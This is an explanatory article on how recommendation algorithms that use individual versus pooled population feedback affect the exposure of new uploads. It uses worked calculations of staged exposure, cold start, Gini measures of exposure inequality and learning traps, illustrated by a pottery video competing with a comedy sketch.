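# Individual and Population Feedback in Recommendation Algorithms: Effects on the Exposure of New Uploads

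## What the two kinds of recommender learn from, and why new uploads are a hard case

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender system, is software that chooses which few items a particular user will see from a very large stock of videos, posts, songs or goods for sale. On YouTube, TikTok or Instagram, the result is the feed, the scrolling list that users see when they open the app. No user could look through the whole stock unaided. In early 2020, YouTube users were uploading 500 hours of video every minute, according to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* The recommender largely determines how many viewers a new video gets.

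Platforms choose what to recommend mainly from records of what users watched, for how long, and what they liked or skipped. They can use these records in two ways. Individual feedback means that a user's own past responses determine what that user sees next. Population feedback means that the platform pools many users' responses to an item and uses the total to set how widely everyone sees it. Most large platforms mix the two. The mix matters to anyone who has just uploaded something, because a new upload has no responses yet, and to creators whose work draws a weaker response than average.

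### From upload to feed

Suppose a potter uploads a video about mending a cracked bowl. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page primer, divides what happens next into moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. If the video passes, it joins a stock of items that can number in the billions. When a viewer opens the app, a fast, fairly crude search narrows these to a few hundred candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for that viewer at that moment, and the platform sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking then changes the order for other reasons, such as to keep one creator from filling five places in a row.

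The score rests mostly on predicted engagement, the estimated chance that the viewer will respond in some way. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code of its For You feed describes a current version. Candidates come from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the platform whose numerical profile lies close to the user's own. A model takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of fifteen different actions on each candidate, among them liking it, replying, lingering over it, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

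score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula of the same type, which gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and also has terms for viewing time and suspected clickbait. With those three weights alone, a video with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.13. The share adds as much to the score as the like, although it is a tenth as likely.

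If the bowl video scores high enough, it appears on the viewer's screen. Each showing of an item to a user is called an impression. The platform logs whether the viewer watches, likes, comments or scrolls past, then updates its records, which changes somebody's next feed. The engagement rate is the share of impressions that draw a response such as a click, a like or a completed view. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University puts this rate below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

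### One response, and whose feed it changes

The clearest case of individual feedback is a feed based only on one viewer's history. The platform keeps a log for each viewer, which might show that they finished eleven pottery videos and skipped nine football clips, and compares each item's characteristics with that log. When the viewer likes a pottery video, more pottery appears in their feed. The like has no effect on other viewers' feeds, including whether they are shown that video.

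A site-wide "most popular" list is the clearest case of population feedback. The platform keeps a running count for each item and needs no information about the person viewing the list. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network whose popularity feed gives a post two points for every reaction and one for every comment, then ranks all recent posts by their points. One like on the bowl video moves it up for everybody, including people who have never watched a pottery video.

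Collaborative filtering lies between these cases. It predicts a user's response from the responses of users with similar histories. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives the example of a viewer, Peter, who likes three films. The system finds three other users who liked the same films. All three also liked *Forrest Gump*, so that becomes Peter's top recommendation. Two of them liked *Pulp Fiction*, which comes next. A like therefore affects what other people are recommended, but only people whose tastes look similar.

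A widely used version, matrix factorisation, represents those similarities by giving each user and each item a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. The predicted response is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. With only two numbers each, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and an item at (0.8, 0.3) give a predicted response of (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75. The system finds the values that best reproduce the recorded responses.

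Researchers more often write "personalised" and "popularity-based" than individual and population feedback, but the two pairs of terms do not quite match. "Personalised" describes the output, a different list for each user. Collaborative filtering is personalised in that sense, yet it relies on other people's responses, as any large system does to a degree. De Pasquale and colleagues note that platforms train their prediction models on logged interactions across many users, so even a score that starts from one person's history depends on patterns in everyone else's. According to the Brookings explainer, a typical personalised ranking model also uses pooled figures directly, such as an item's number of likes. A purely individual feed hardly exists at scale, and platforms differ in how much weight they give an item's pooled record relative to the viewer's own history.

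### Cold start

A minute after upload, no one has watched the bowl video, so a recommender has neither a view count nor the responses of similar viewers to learn from. Recommending an item, or serving a user, with no response history is usually called the cold-start problem. Matrix factorisation infers an item's numbers from responses to it, and *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes those numbers as undefined or badly estimated when there are no responses. Models that combine many signals have a milder form of the problem. The ranking models at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, rely on features taken from engagement history, and *Warmer for Less* (2025) reports that they are less accurate on new items that lack those features.

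Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025), in *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, tested how many interactions make an item "warm" on four public datasets: film ratings, beer reviews, the portfolio site Behance and Amazon beauty products. They took items with known histories, deleted all but a chosen number of interactions, retrained the recommender and checked how often the item appeared in users' top recommendations. They set the threshold at the number of interactions where this frequency rose most steeply. Across four collaborative-filtering models, it fell between 6 and 15 interactions. Reaching it takes many more impressions, because most viewers don't respond. At an engagement rate of 1%, six responses take about 600 impressions and fifteen take about 1,500; at 5%, the range is 120 to 300. The conversion is rough, because a film rating differs from a like on a short video, and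 the test items were established ones with their histories cut down, which may behave differently from new items.

A platform can make up for the lack of feedback on a new upload in two ways. It can estimate the item's appeal from its content (title, images, sound, text) and from how the creator's earlier uploads did. It can also use trial impressions, showing the item to some users and recording what they do. Showing items of uncertain appeal to learn how users respond is called exploration. In staged exposure, a common form of exploration, the platform shows a new item to a small group first, and to larger groups only if the response passes a threshold. Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* describes a first step of this kind, in which every eligible video is shown to a small audience, whether or not those viewers follow the account.

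Recommenders can predict only roughly how people will respond to a new upload. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a 2016 attempt to predict how often users would retweet a given tweet. The best model explained no more than half the variance, and it barely beat a model that ignored the tweet's content and used only information about the account. Software analyzes content much better now, so the result probably understates how well content-based predictions work today. Reliance on the creator's record is a more lasting concern. A newcomer has no record, and De Pasquale and colleagues point out that models trained on past logs can systematically underrate items from creators who had little earlier exposure.

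Cold start also affects the two designs differently. A feed based on individual feedback can recommend the bowl video before anyone has responded to it, provided the software recognises pottery and some viewers have a history of watching it. But it cannot infer from this whether the bowl video is a good pottery video, and each viewer's reaction improves its predictions only for that viewer. A popularity list starts with no information about the video, but each trial impression informs its estimate for the whole audience, so a misleading response distorts that shared estimate.

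In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), Wang, Jiao and colleagues at Google built a check for new short videos that uses both kinds of information. Their system predicts how likely a given user is to be satisfied with a video. It also estimates the video's satisfaction rate across all viewers so far (satisfactions divided by impressions), with a margin of uncertainty. If the user's predicted likelihood is more than two standard deviations below the estimated rate, the system withholds the video from that user and saves the impression for a better match. For example, suppose the estimate starts as if one viewer had been satisfied and one had not. Before any impressions, the estimate is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the cut-off is below zero and the check excludes nobody. After 100 impressions and 40 satisfied viewers, the estimate is 0.40 with a standard deviation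 of 0.05, and the check excludes users whose predicted likelihood is below about 0.31. Wang and colleagues observe that the estimate changes quickly over the first few hundred impressions, so they update it with as little delay as possible.

### Measuring who gets seen

Exposure is the number of impressions an item or a creator receives. Some researchers weight each impression by its position in the list, because users pay more attention to the top. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common formula in which an impression at position *r* counts as 1/log₂(*r* + 1), so the first position counts as 1, the second as 0.63 and the third as 0.5.

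Coverage is the share of items or creators that the system recommends at least once. It records who was reached and leaves out how much each received: a recommender may cover many items while giving most impressions to a handful, as *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) notes. The Gini coefficient fills that gap. It runs from 0, where all receive the same exposure, towards 1, where one receives all of it. To compute it, sort the *n* creators from least to most exposed, call their exposures *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and take

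G = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *r*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *r*ᵢ)

With five creators, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. If the platform gives four creators 60 impressions each and the fifth 760, for a total of 1,000, the numerator is −240 − 120 + 0 + 120 + 3,040 = 2,800, the denominator is 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, and G is 0.56.

| Impressions for the five creators | Coverage | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 100% | 0 |
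| 60, 60, 60, 60, 760 | 100% | 0.56 |
| 0, 0, 100, 400, 500 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1,000 | 20% | 0.80 |

The last row shows the highest Gini possible with five creators. This maximum is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 1 only in large groups, so a Gini from a small sample is not directly comparable with one from a whole platform. The two middle rows have the same Gini, but one platform has a single star and a modest audience for everyone else, while the other gives two creators no exposure at all. That difference would matter a great deal to a newcomer. Li and colleagues found that this kind of ambiguity affects real comparisons. On three datasets, the fairness ranking of recommendation methods often reversed when they shifted the inequality measure's emphasis from the least exposed creators to the most exposed.

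Exposure can also be unequal among videos but equal among creators, or the reverse. If five creators upload two videos each, and one video in each pair gets 200 impressions while the other gets none, the Gini is 0.5 among videos and 0 among creators. If one creator instead uploads six videos and the other four upload one each, and every video gets 100 impressions, the Gini is 0 among videos and 0.4 among creators by total exposure. Li and colleagues score each creator on the average exposure of their items, which would make the second case perfectly equal. Morini and colleagues use the total. Neither choice is wrong, because the average measures how the system treats an upload and the total measures how much audience a person ends up with.

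The gap between posts and creators is large in the simulation by Morini and colleagues. With 1,000 simulated users, 30 days and a feed that lists the newest posts, the Gini was 0.68 among posts and about 0.32 among creators. Only 38.5% of posts ever appeared in a feed, but nearly every creator did. This is probably mostly because a post's success depended on when it went up, while each creator's good and bad luck with timing evened out over the month. All the simulated users posted with the same probability, so their luck could even out more easily than on a platform where some people upload daily and others once.

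### Categories that draw fewer responses

A disfavoured category is a group of items, defined by topic or by who made them, that draws fewer responses on average than other items of equal quality. The definition specifies equal quality because responses are a poor measure of it. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024) gives the example of educational posts, which may be very useful but provoke no reaction, while a controversial post can draw many reactions from people who dislike it.

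The most ordinary reason for a lower response is taste. Viewers may enjoy slow craft videos a little less than comedy. Another reason is prejudice against the person who made the item. *Individual Concerns with Recommendation Algorithms*, in Social Media, Ethics, and Automation, gives the example of the standard advice that YouTube creators should put their faces on preview images, which may work badly for Black creators if many viewers are biased against Black people, knowingly or not. The interested audience may also be small. Most people have no use for a video on glazing chemistry, but a few want it badly. In each case the platform's log records an impression without a response, so the log alone cannot show which reason applies.

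The log can show how the lower response is spread across viewers. Under uniform disfavour, nearly every user responds a little less to the category. Under split disfavour, most users respond much less, while a minority responds more. Suppose other videos draw a response from 10% of impressions. A category that gets 9% from everyone faces uniform disfavour. One that gets 5% from four-fifths of viewers and 25% from the remaining fifth also averages 9%, but faces split disfavour. The pooled engagement rate is the same in both cases, but individual histories differ, and a recommender can use them to show the split category to the viewers who respond to it most. Under uniform disfavour there is no such minority. A small interested audience produces the split pattern almost by definition, whereas taste and prejudice can produce either.

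Amplification is an exposure gap between categories that is larger than the gap in users' responses. If a category draws 10% fewer responses and gets 10% fewer impressions, the system has not amplified the difference. When tastes are split, *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) uses the size of the minority as the benchmark. If 10% of viewers prefer one kind of content and 90% prefer another, a recommender with perfect information about each viewer gives the minority's content 10% of recommendations. A recommender with no information about individuals does best by showing everyone what the majority likes, so the minority's content gets no recommendations.

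De Pasquale and colleagues stress that ranking concentrates attention at the top of the list, so small differences in score can become large differences in visibility even when every score is right. If a video with a 10% response rate is first in every feed and one with a 9% rate is second, the position weights above give the second video 0.63 of the first's exposure. A 10% gap in response has become a 37% gap in exposure. Whether that is unfair depends on the standard. Under one standard, set out in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), exposure should be proportional to an item's relevance to users, so a niche film may fairly appear less often than a blockbuster. Under another, all items should get equal exposure regardless of relevance, so even a 10% gap in exposure would be unfair.

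## One new video under each design: a worked calculation

Suppose the potter uploads the bowl video on the same morning that another creator posts a comedy sketch. The videos are equally good, but comedy draws a response from 10% of viewers and pottery from 8%, so pottery is a disfavoured category. These response rates are invented, and real platforms combine many more signals. This 1.25-fold gap in response can lead to a much larger, equal or smaller gap in impressions, depending on the rule that allocates them.

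### Population feedback in two rounds

Under staged exposure, the platform shows each video to 100 random viewers. If at least 10 respond, it shows the video to 500 more random viewers, and if at least 50 of those respond, it releases the video to a general audience. The threshold is 10% in both rounds. These group sizes resemble those in researchers' models of short-video platforms. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts each simulated upload with about 100 impressions and moves the stronger ones up to about 500. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) uses pools of 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers, which it also presents as illustrative.

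Luck plays a part in whether 10 viewers out of 100 respond. If each viewer responds independently with probability *p*, the number of responses follows the binomial distribution, and the chance that at least *s* of *n* viewers respond is

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *s* to *k* = *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responders from *n* viewers. The chance of exactly ten responses from 100 viewers is 0.132 for the sketch and 0.102 for the bowl video. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of ten, eleven, twelve and so on, up to 100 responses.

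Factories use the same formula to decide whether to accept a shipment. In an example from *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, an inspector tests 52 items and accepts the shipment if no more than three are defective. A shipment with 4% defects passes 85% of the time, and one with 8% defects passes 39% of the time. The formula assumes that the sample is a small fraction of the whole, which is easily true for a platform with millions of users. It also assumes that viewers respond independently, which is less safe because viewers who can see a like count may copy one another.

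| Round | Sketch (10%) | Bowl video (8%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 responses from 100 | 0.549 | 0.278 | 2.0 |
| At least 50 responses from 500 | 0.522 | 0.062 | 8.4 |
| Both rounds | 0.286 | 0.017 | 17 |

The sketch's response rate is 1.25 times the bowl video's, but its chance of reaching the general audience is 17 times as high. Most of this difference arises in the larger round. From 100 viewers, the bowl video gets 8 responses on average, two short of the bar, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so it can pass with ordinary luck. From 500 viewers it gets 40 on average, ten short, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The shortfall is five times as large while the standard deviation has only a little more than doubled, so the video is much less likely to pass. The sketch averages exactly the bar in both rounds, so its chance of passing each one stays near one half.

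The two ratios multiply because a video has to pass both rounds. If the platform adds a third round with 2,500 viewers and requires 250 responses to pass, the sketch gets through all three rounds 15% of the time and the bowl video about once in 280,000 attempts. Researchers have found the same compounding in careers. *Insidious Nonetheless* (2021) builds on a 1996 simulation by Martell and colleagues, in which small gender biases in performance reviews produced large disparities in a company's upper ranks.

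The ratio of impressions is smaller than the ratio of chances because both videos receive their trial impressions whether or not they pass. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, writes expected exposure as *q* + *H* × P, where *q* is the number of guaranteed impressions, P the chance of passing and *H* the exposure that follows a pass. With two rounds, expected exposure also includes the second round's 500 impressions multiplied by the chance of reaching that round. If reaching the general audience brings 10,000 impressions, the expected total is about 3,240 for the sketch and about 410 for the bowl video, a ratio of 8. If it brings a million, the ratio is 16.

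The sketch also fails 71% of the time, even though it matches the bar. If two creators upload equally appealing sketches, there is a 41% chance that only one reaches the general audience. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) describes how such early random differences between creators of similar quality grow over time, through social influence and the recommender itself.

### Where the bar sits and how many viewers take part

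The 17-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of a 10% bar. With the same two videos and the same groups of 100 and 500 viewers, other bars give these chances of passing both rounds:

| Bar | Responses needed | Sketch | Bowl video | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6, then 30 | 94% | 79% | 1.2 |
| 8% | 8, then 40 | 75% | 29% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 10, then 50 | 29% | 1.7% | 17 |
| 12% | 12, then 60 | 2.4% | 0.012% | about 200 |

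At a 6% threshold, the gap in reach is slightly smaller than the gap in response, so the system does not amplify the disfavour. At 12%, almost no videos pass, and nearly all that do are comedy.

Nguyen gives a formula for how steeply the chance of passing rises with a video's response rate. The curve is steepest at a rate of (*s* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For a bar of 10 responses from 100 viewers, that is 9/99, or 9.1%, which falls between the two videos' rates. Near that point, one extra percentage point of response adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of passing. For 50 responses from 500 viewers, the steepest point is 9.8% and the gain is about 30 points. Nguyen advises platforms to set the bar so that many newcomers are near this steep stretch, where making a slightly better video raises the chance of passing the most. But the model treats the response rate as the video's quality, so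 it leaves out the effect of disfavour. When disfavour lowers the response to an equally good video, the chance of passing also falls most, in percentage points, on the steep stretch.

Larger trials reduce the role of luck. This widens the gap between the two videos when the bar lies between their response rates and closes it when the bar lies below both. With a 10% bar and groups of 500 and then 2,500, the sketch passes both rounds 27% of the time, much as before, while the bowl video, with its 8% response rate, passes about once in 80,000 attempts. With a 6% bar and the same groups, over 99% of sketches and 96% of bowl videos pass.

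Smaller groups have the opposite effect. With 20 viewers and then 100, and a 10% bar, the sketch passes 33% of the time and the bowl video 13%, a ratio of 2.5. Chance helps the disfavoured video here, but it would help a bad video just as much. Platforms may end up with smaller groups unintentionally. Zou and Xu point out that trial viewing draws on a fixed supply of user attention, so if uploads grow fivefold and the total number of trial views stays the same, each video gets a fifth as many trial viewers. Groups of 100 and 500 would then become groups of 20 and 100.

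The bar can also differ by category. In Zou and Xu's account, which draws on their work in the industry, a video advances if it does better than the average of *similar* items. If "similar" means other pottery videos, the bowl video faces an 8% bar and passes both rounds 29% of the time, the same as the sketch at 10%, so the gap disappears. If "similar" means all short videos, the 17-fold gap returns. However, a separate bar for each category would equally protect a category that draws fewer responses because its videos are worse.

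Testing new items continuously also helps. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. An item leaves the trial pool when it has collected enough positive responses, or when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate (the upper end of a confidence interval) falls below a cut-off. Pinterest does not publish its settings, so suppose that 50 responses are enough, the cut-off is 10% and the confidence interval is 95%. A bowl video running steadily at 8% would reach 50 responses after 625 impressions, before the platform would drop it at about 700. The sketch would need 500 impressions. Both succeed, but the bowl video needs 125 more trial impressions because of the disfavour. Random swings would still eliminate some bowl videos early, but far fewer than a single pass-or-fail test would.

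### The same 8% from two different audiences

So far the disfavour has been uniform. Now suppose that it is split: one fifth of users respond to pottery 30% of the time and everyone else 2.5% of the time. The average is still 8%:

(0.2 × 30%) + (0.8 × 2.5%) = 6% + 2% = 8%

A random viewer still has an 8% chance of responding, so every figure for the bowl video in the staged trials stays the same. If the platform happened to draw exactly 20 interested viewers and 80 others, the chance of passing the first round would fall from 0.28 to 0.26.

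The bowl video does much better if the platform picks trial viewers who are likely to be interested. If all 100 were interested, the video would average 30 responses and almost never miss the bar. Raising the share of interested users in the trial group from 20% to 27% would be enough to bring its expected response rate to 10%, matching the sketch. Zou and Xu say that platforms send a new item first to people who may be interested, which is a step away from pure population feedback.

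### Individual feedback after ten older videos

The platform needs individual histories to choose those viewers. A feed that uses only these histories could show each user ten older pottery videos, then keep showing pottery, including the new bowl video, to users who responded to at least one. A user who responds to each video with probability *p* passes this test with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The table also includes a stricter test that requires two responses.

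| Category and users | Response rate | Keep it after one response in ten | Keep it after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, all users | 10% | 65% | 26% |
| Pottery, uniform disfavour | 8% | 57% | 19% |
| Pottery, split: interested fifth | 30% | 97% | 85% |
| Pottery, split: everyone else | 2.5% | 22% | 2% |

Under uniform disfavour, the one-response rule gives comedy 1.15 times pottery's audience, which is less than the 1.25-fold difference in response. This rule dampens the disfavour because users respond too rarely for ten videos to reveal much. The two-response rule mildly amplifies it, raising the audience ratio to 1.4.

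Under split disfavour, the one-response rule leaves pottery in the feeds of 37% of users, compared with 57% under uniform disfavour. But slightly over half of that 37% belong to the interested fifth. This smaller audience has a response rate of 17% and supplies 78% of the responses that pottery would get if every user saw it. The potter keeps nearly all the interested viewers and loses many impressions that would have drawn no response. The stricter rule separates interested from uninterested users even more cleanly, so a strict rule can serve a minority taste well but harm a category that everyone likes slightly less.

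Of the users who would respond to 10% of comedy videos, 35% will by chance respond to none of their first ten. The feed then stops showing them comedy, so it also stops collecting the evidence that would correct the error. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the idea that one burn is enough to keep someone away from stoves for good. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when a poor first impression only reduces later sampling rather than ending it. In one of Denrell's examples, a learner twice tries something whose true average value is zero, then tries it ten more times if the first average is positive and only once more if it is negative. Afterward, 59% of learners have an average below zero.

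The same thing happens in staged trials, where a lucky video gets a second test on 500 viewers and an unlucky one gets none. A feed can undo much of this effect by showing users a dropped category again. If users who dropped a category later see ten more of its videos, and one response restores it, 88% keep comedy and 81% keep pottery under uniform disfavour, a ratio of 1.08. Denrell notes that the bias disappears in the long run as samples accumulate, but a feed that drops a category entirely stops collecting samples from it.

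### When each user sees only the better category

Many ranking systems compare a category with the alternatives rather than checking whether it is good enough on its own. Suppose the feed estimates each user's response rates to comedy and to pottery from the videos the user has already seen, and shows only the category with the higher estimate, choosing at random if they tie. The table gives the share of users who end up with pottery.

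| Past videos seen in each category | Uniform: all users | Split: interested fifth | Split: everyone else | Split: all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 87% | 26% | 39% |
| 100 | 31% | over 99% | 1% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

With ten videos, the estimates are so noisy that the feed chooses pottery for 44% of users under uniform disfavour, even though all of them prefer comedy. With a thousand videos, it chooses pottery for 6% of users, and with ten thousand, for fewer than one in a million. Every user likes pottery four-fifths as much as comedy, yet with enough videos the feed shows it to almost nobody. The feed is fully personalised and uses no pooled popularity count, but each user's own history leads to the same result.

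Under split disfavour, more data also shrinks pottery's audience, until only the interested fifth see it. The platform benefits too, because the average response rate rises to 14%, compared with 10% if everyone saw comedy. Under uniform disfavour the same rule gains much less. A feed that alternated evenly between the two categories would draw responses from 9% of impressions, and excluding pottery raises that to 10%.

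A feed can also mix categories. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) traces the all-or-nothing result to the goal of maximising the total expected value of all recommended items, as if the user would watch them all. If the user will watch only one, a second option from another category is valuable in case the first doesn't appeal. In a simple version of the paper's model, the best list gives each category a share equal to the chance that the user prefers it. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods that aim for such proportional lists, takes its standard example from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, in which someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get recommendations in about the same mix.

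Peng and colleagues describe the range between these extremes with one number, γ. Applied to the two response rates, it gives

pottery's share = 8^γ / (8^γ + 10^γ)

At γ = 0, the categories split the feed evenly. At γ = 1, pottery gets 44%, so the 1.25-fold gap in response produces an equal gap in exposure. The feed's response rate is then 9.1%, 0.9 percentage points below that of an all-comedy feed. Pottery's share falls to 39% at γ = 2 and about 10% at γ = 10, and it approaches zero as γ increases further. The gap in response is the same in every case, so the differences in pottery's exposure come only from the rule.

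### The record a newcomer inherits

Other people made the ten older pottery videos in these examples. When the potter uploads the bowl video, those videos have already determined which users the individual feed shows pottery to, regardless of the bowl video's quality. Suppose the bowl video is exceptional and 15% of viewers would respond to it. Under uniform disfavour, with long histories and a feed that shows only the better category, hardly anyone would see it. It would pass both rounds of the staged trial 94% of the time, although that trial looked harsh for an 8% video. The outcomes differ because population feedback measures responses to the video itself, while this type of individual feedback relies on responses to its category. A feed that used finer characteristics than "pottery" would do better, provided that users had responded to those characteristics before.

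The calculation also assumed that every user had seen ten pottery videos, but most users of a large platform have no recent history with most categories. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that categories a user has not seen recently account for only 6.2% of exposure on the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. When nothing in a user's history relates to a category, the ranking model's predictions move towards the population average. Fan and colleagues found that the model's predictions were about 15% higher than users' actual response for unfamiliar categories, compared with 4% for familiar ones, and that the model barely distinguished between unfamiliar items.

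In the split example, that fallback would predict an 8% response to pottery for every new user, which is three times too high for most users and far too low for the interested fifth. A feed that shows only the category with the higher predicted response would always choose comedy, at 10%, and never find the users who respond to pottery 30% of the time. Until the platform uses some impressions to find them, split disfavour has the same effect as uniform disfavour.

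Staged trials can carry an inherited record too. Pinterest estimates a new item's engagement rate by blending a prior guess with what users have done so far:

estimated rate = (α*N* + *e*) / (*N* + *n*)

Here α is the prior guess, *N* is its weight in impressions, and *e* and *n* are the numbers of responses and impressions so far. Gudmundsson and colleagues first based the prior on past engagement with the provider's content, and later on a model that uses the content itself and information from outside Pinterest. Suppose a platform instead used each category's past rate, with a weight of 100 impressions. If each video gets 10 responses from 100 viewers, the sketch's estimate is (10 + 10)/200 = 10%, but the bowl video's is (8 + 10)/200 = 9%. The bowl video needs at least 12 responses to reach 10%, and its chance of getting them is 10%, compared with 28% when the trial alone decided. The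 lower response to pottery now counts against the potter twice, through other potters' videos and through the trial.

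## What mathematical models show about individual and population feedback

The figures for the potter's video came from invented response rates and a few specific rules. Mathematical models are meant to give results that hold for any response rates, as long as the models' assumptions are met. Usually one assumption produces most of the result, and a platform that doesn't meet it can behave quite differently.

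### One estimate for everybody

Several of these models are versions of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payout rates. The gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played, and must divide plays between finding the best machine and using it. For a recommender, the arms are items, a play is an impression and a payout is a click.

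*Recommendation Systems with Unfairness and Feedback Loops*, a student poster by Patterson at Georgia Tech, models a platform where a majority and a minority of users prefer different items. The algorithm cannot tell the groups apart, so it keeps one click estimate per item, pooled over all users. It shows each visitor one item. Over time, the probability that users see their preferred item tends to 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. The gap in total value received by the two groups grows in proportion to time. In Patterson's simulations, the groups do about equally well during early exploration, before the algorithm settles on a single item.

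A pooled learner keeps one estimate per item, so it can pick only one best item for all users. In the earlier example of split disfavour, it compares pottery's average of 8% with comedy's 10% and chooses comedy for everybody. Every 1,000 impressions that go to the fifth of users interested in pottery then draw about 100 responses, instead of the 300 that pottery would draw.

More exploration does not help. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method, ranks items by the top of the plausible range for their click rate, which favors items with few impressions. Patterson finds that UCB produces the same outcome. The extra impressions make the pooled estimate for pottery more accurate, but the accurate figure is 8%, which is still below 10%.

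This result depends on the assumption that the algorithm does not distinguish between groups. If it kept separate estimates for the two groups, recommendations to each would converge on that group's favourite. Patterson proposes a version of UCB that does this, inferring groups from behaviour where the platform does not observe them. Extra slots would help less reliably. With three slots per visit, pottery gets a place only if no more than two items have a higher pooled rate, and the majority may have many favourites.

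Patterson, stating the result informally, describes the winner as the item the majority prefers, which is not always right. A pooled learner favours the item with the highest average response, so a small group with strong tastes can sometimes determine what everyone is shown. If the interested fifth responded to pottery 45% of the time, the pooled rate would be 9% + 2% = 11%, and the learner would show pottery to everyone, including the four-fifths who hardly ever respond to it.

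### Learning traps

The pooled estimate in that example is correct, but in a learning trap the estimate is wrong and the system has stopped collecting the data that would correct it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023), a survey of economic theory, uses the term for employers who learn too little about workers from disfavoured groups. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models hiring as a bandit problem. Firms that have hired few people from a group can underestimate it, so they keep hiring few and the underestimate persists.

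The same thing can happen to a category of videos. Suppose that pottery and comedy both have a true response rate of 10%. The platform has shown comedy so often that its estimate for comedy is almost exactly 10%, but it has shown pottery only 30 times. There is a 41% chance that pottery has drawn two responses or fewer, which puts its estimate below 7%. A platform that always shows the category with the higher estimate will then stop showing pottery permanently. If pottery had drawn five responses, the platform would have shown it more and discovered the overestimate. The platform therefore corrects overestimates of pottery but not underestimates. This is also the hot stove effect, but one unlucky run now removes pottery from every feed rather than from one user's. Here exploration does help, because a system that favours rarely shown items to allow for their uncertain estimates will show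 pottery again.

An unlucky start is not necessary. Che, Kim and Zhong (2020), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, a preliminary draft, model a marketplace in which two groups of sellers are identical in size and quality. Each seller is of high or low quality at any moment and switches between the two at a rate δ. Buyers see only a rating, good or bad, and the seller's group. After each sale, a wrong rating is corrected with probability α. If well-rated sellers make sales at a rate ψ, the share of them who really are of high quality is

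μ = 1 − δ / (2δ + αψ)

With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, μ rises from 78% when ψ is 1 to 86% when ψ is 2, because more sales mean more checks, which remove more of the low-quality sellers. If buyers happen to favour well-rated sellers from group 1, a good rating in group 1 becomes more trustworthy than the same rating in group 2, which justifies the buyers' preference. For badly rated sellers, the feedback has the opposite effect. Extra sales let high-quality sellers earn good ratings, so those who remain badly rated are worse on average, and buyers lose their reason to favour them.

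Crowding weakens the loop, because a buyer who seeks out popular sellers is less likely to get one. Che and colleagues prove that unequal treatment can sustain itself only if crowding is mild enough and the number of buyers falls within a middle range. Ratings contain little information about any seller when there are very few buyers, and when there are very many, ratings are accurate for both groups, so knowing a seller's group adds no information. They also argue that equal treatment can be unstable, meaning that a small shift of attention toward one group grows.

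In this model the rating system treats both groups identically, and the discrimination comes from buyers who interpret the same rating differently for each group. Hiding group membership from the software would therefore not be enough to prevent discrimination if users can still see it. The model covers markets with sales, such as home rentals or freelance work. In a feed, a ranking model that takes the creator's category as an input could have the same effect as the buyers, but Che and colleagues do not analyse that case.

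Whether an early disadvantage lasts can also depend on what kind of event reveals quality. Onuchic describes work by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici on two workers who start out almost equal. When the employer learns from successes, the two end up being treated equally on average, but when the employer learns from failures, the early gap widens. If the employer tries the slightly favoured worker first and learns from successes, a spell without one lowers the employer's opinion of that worker until the other gets a turn. If the employer learns from failures, a spell without one raises that opinion, and the other worker keeps waiting. By analogy, an overlooked category might recover more easily in a feed that relies on likes than in one that relies on reports and complaints, though this extrapolates from a model of hiring.

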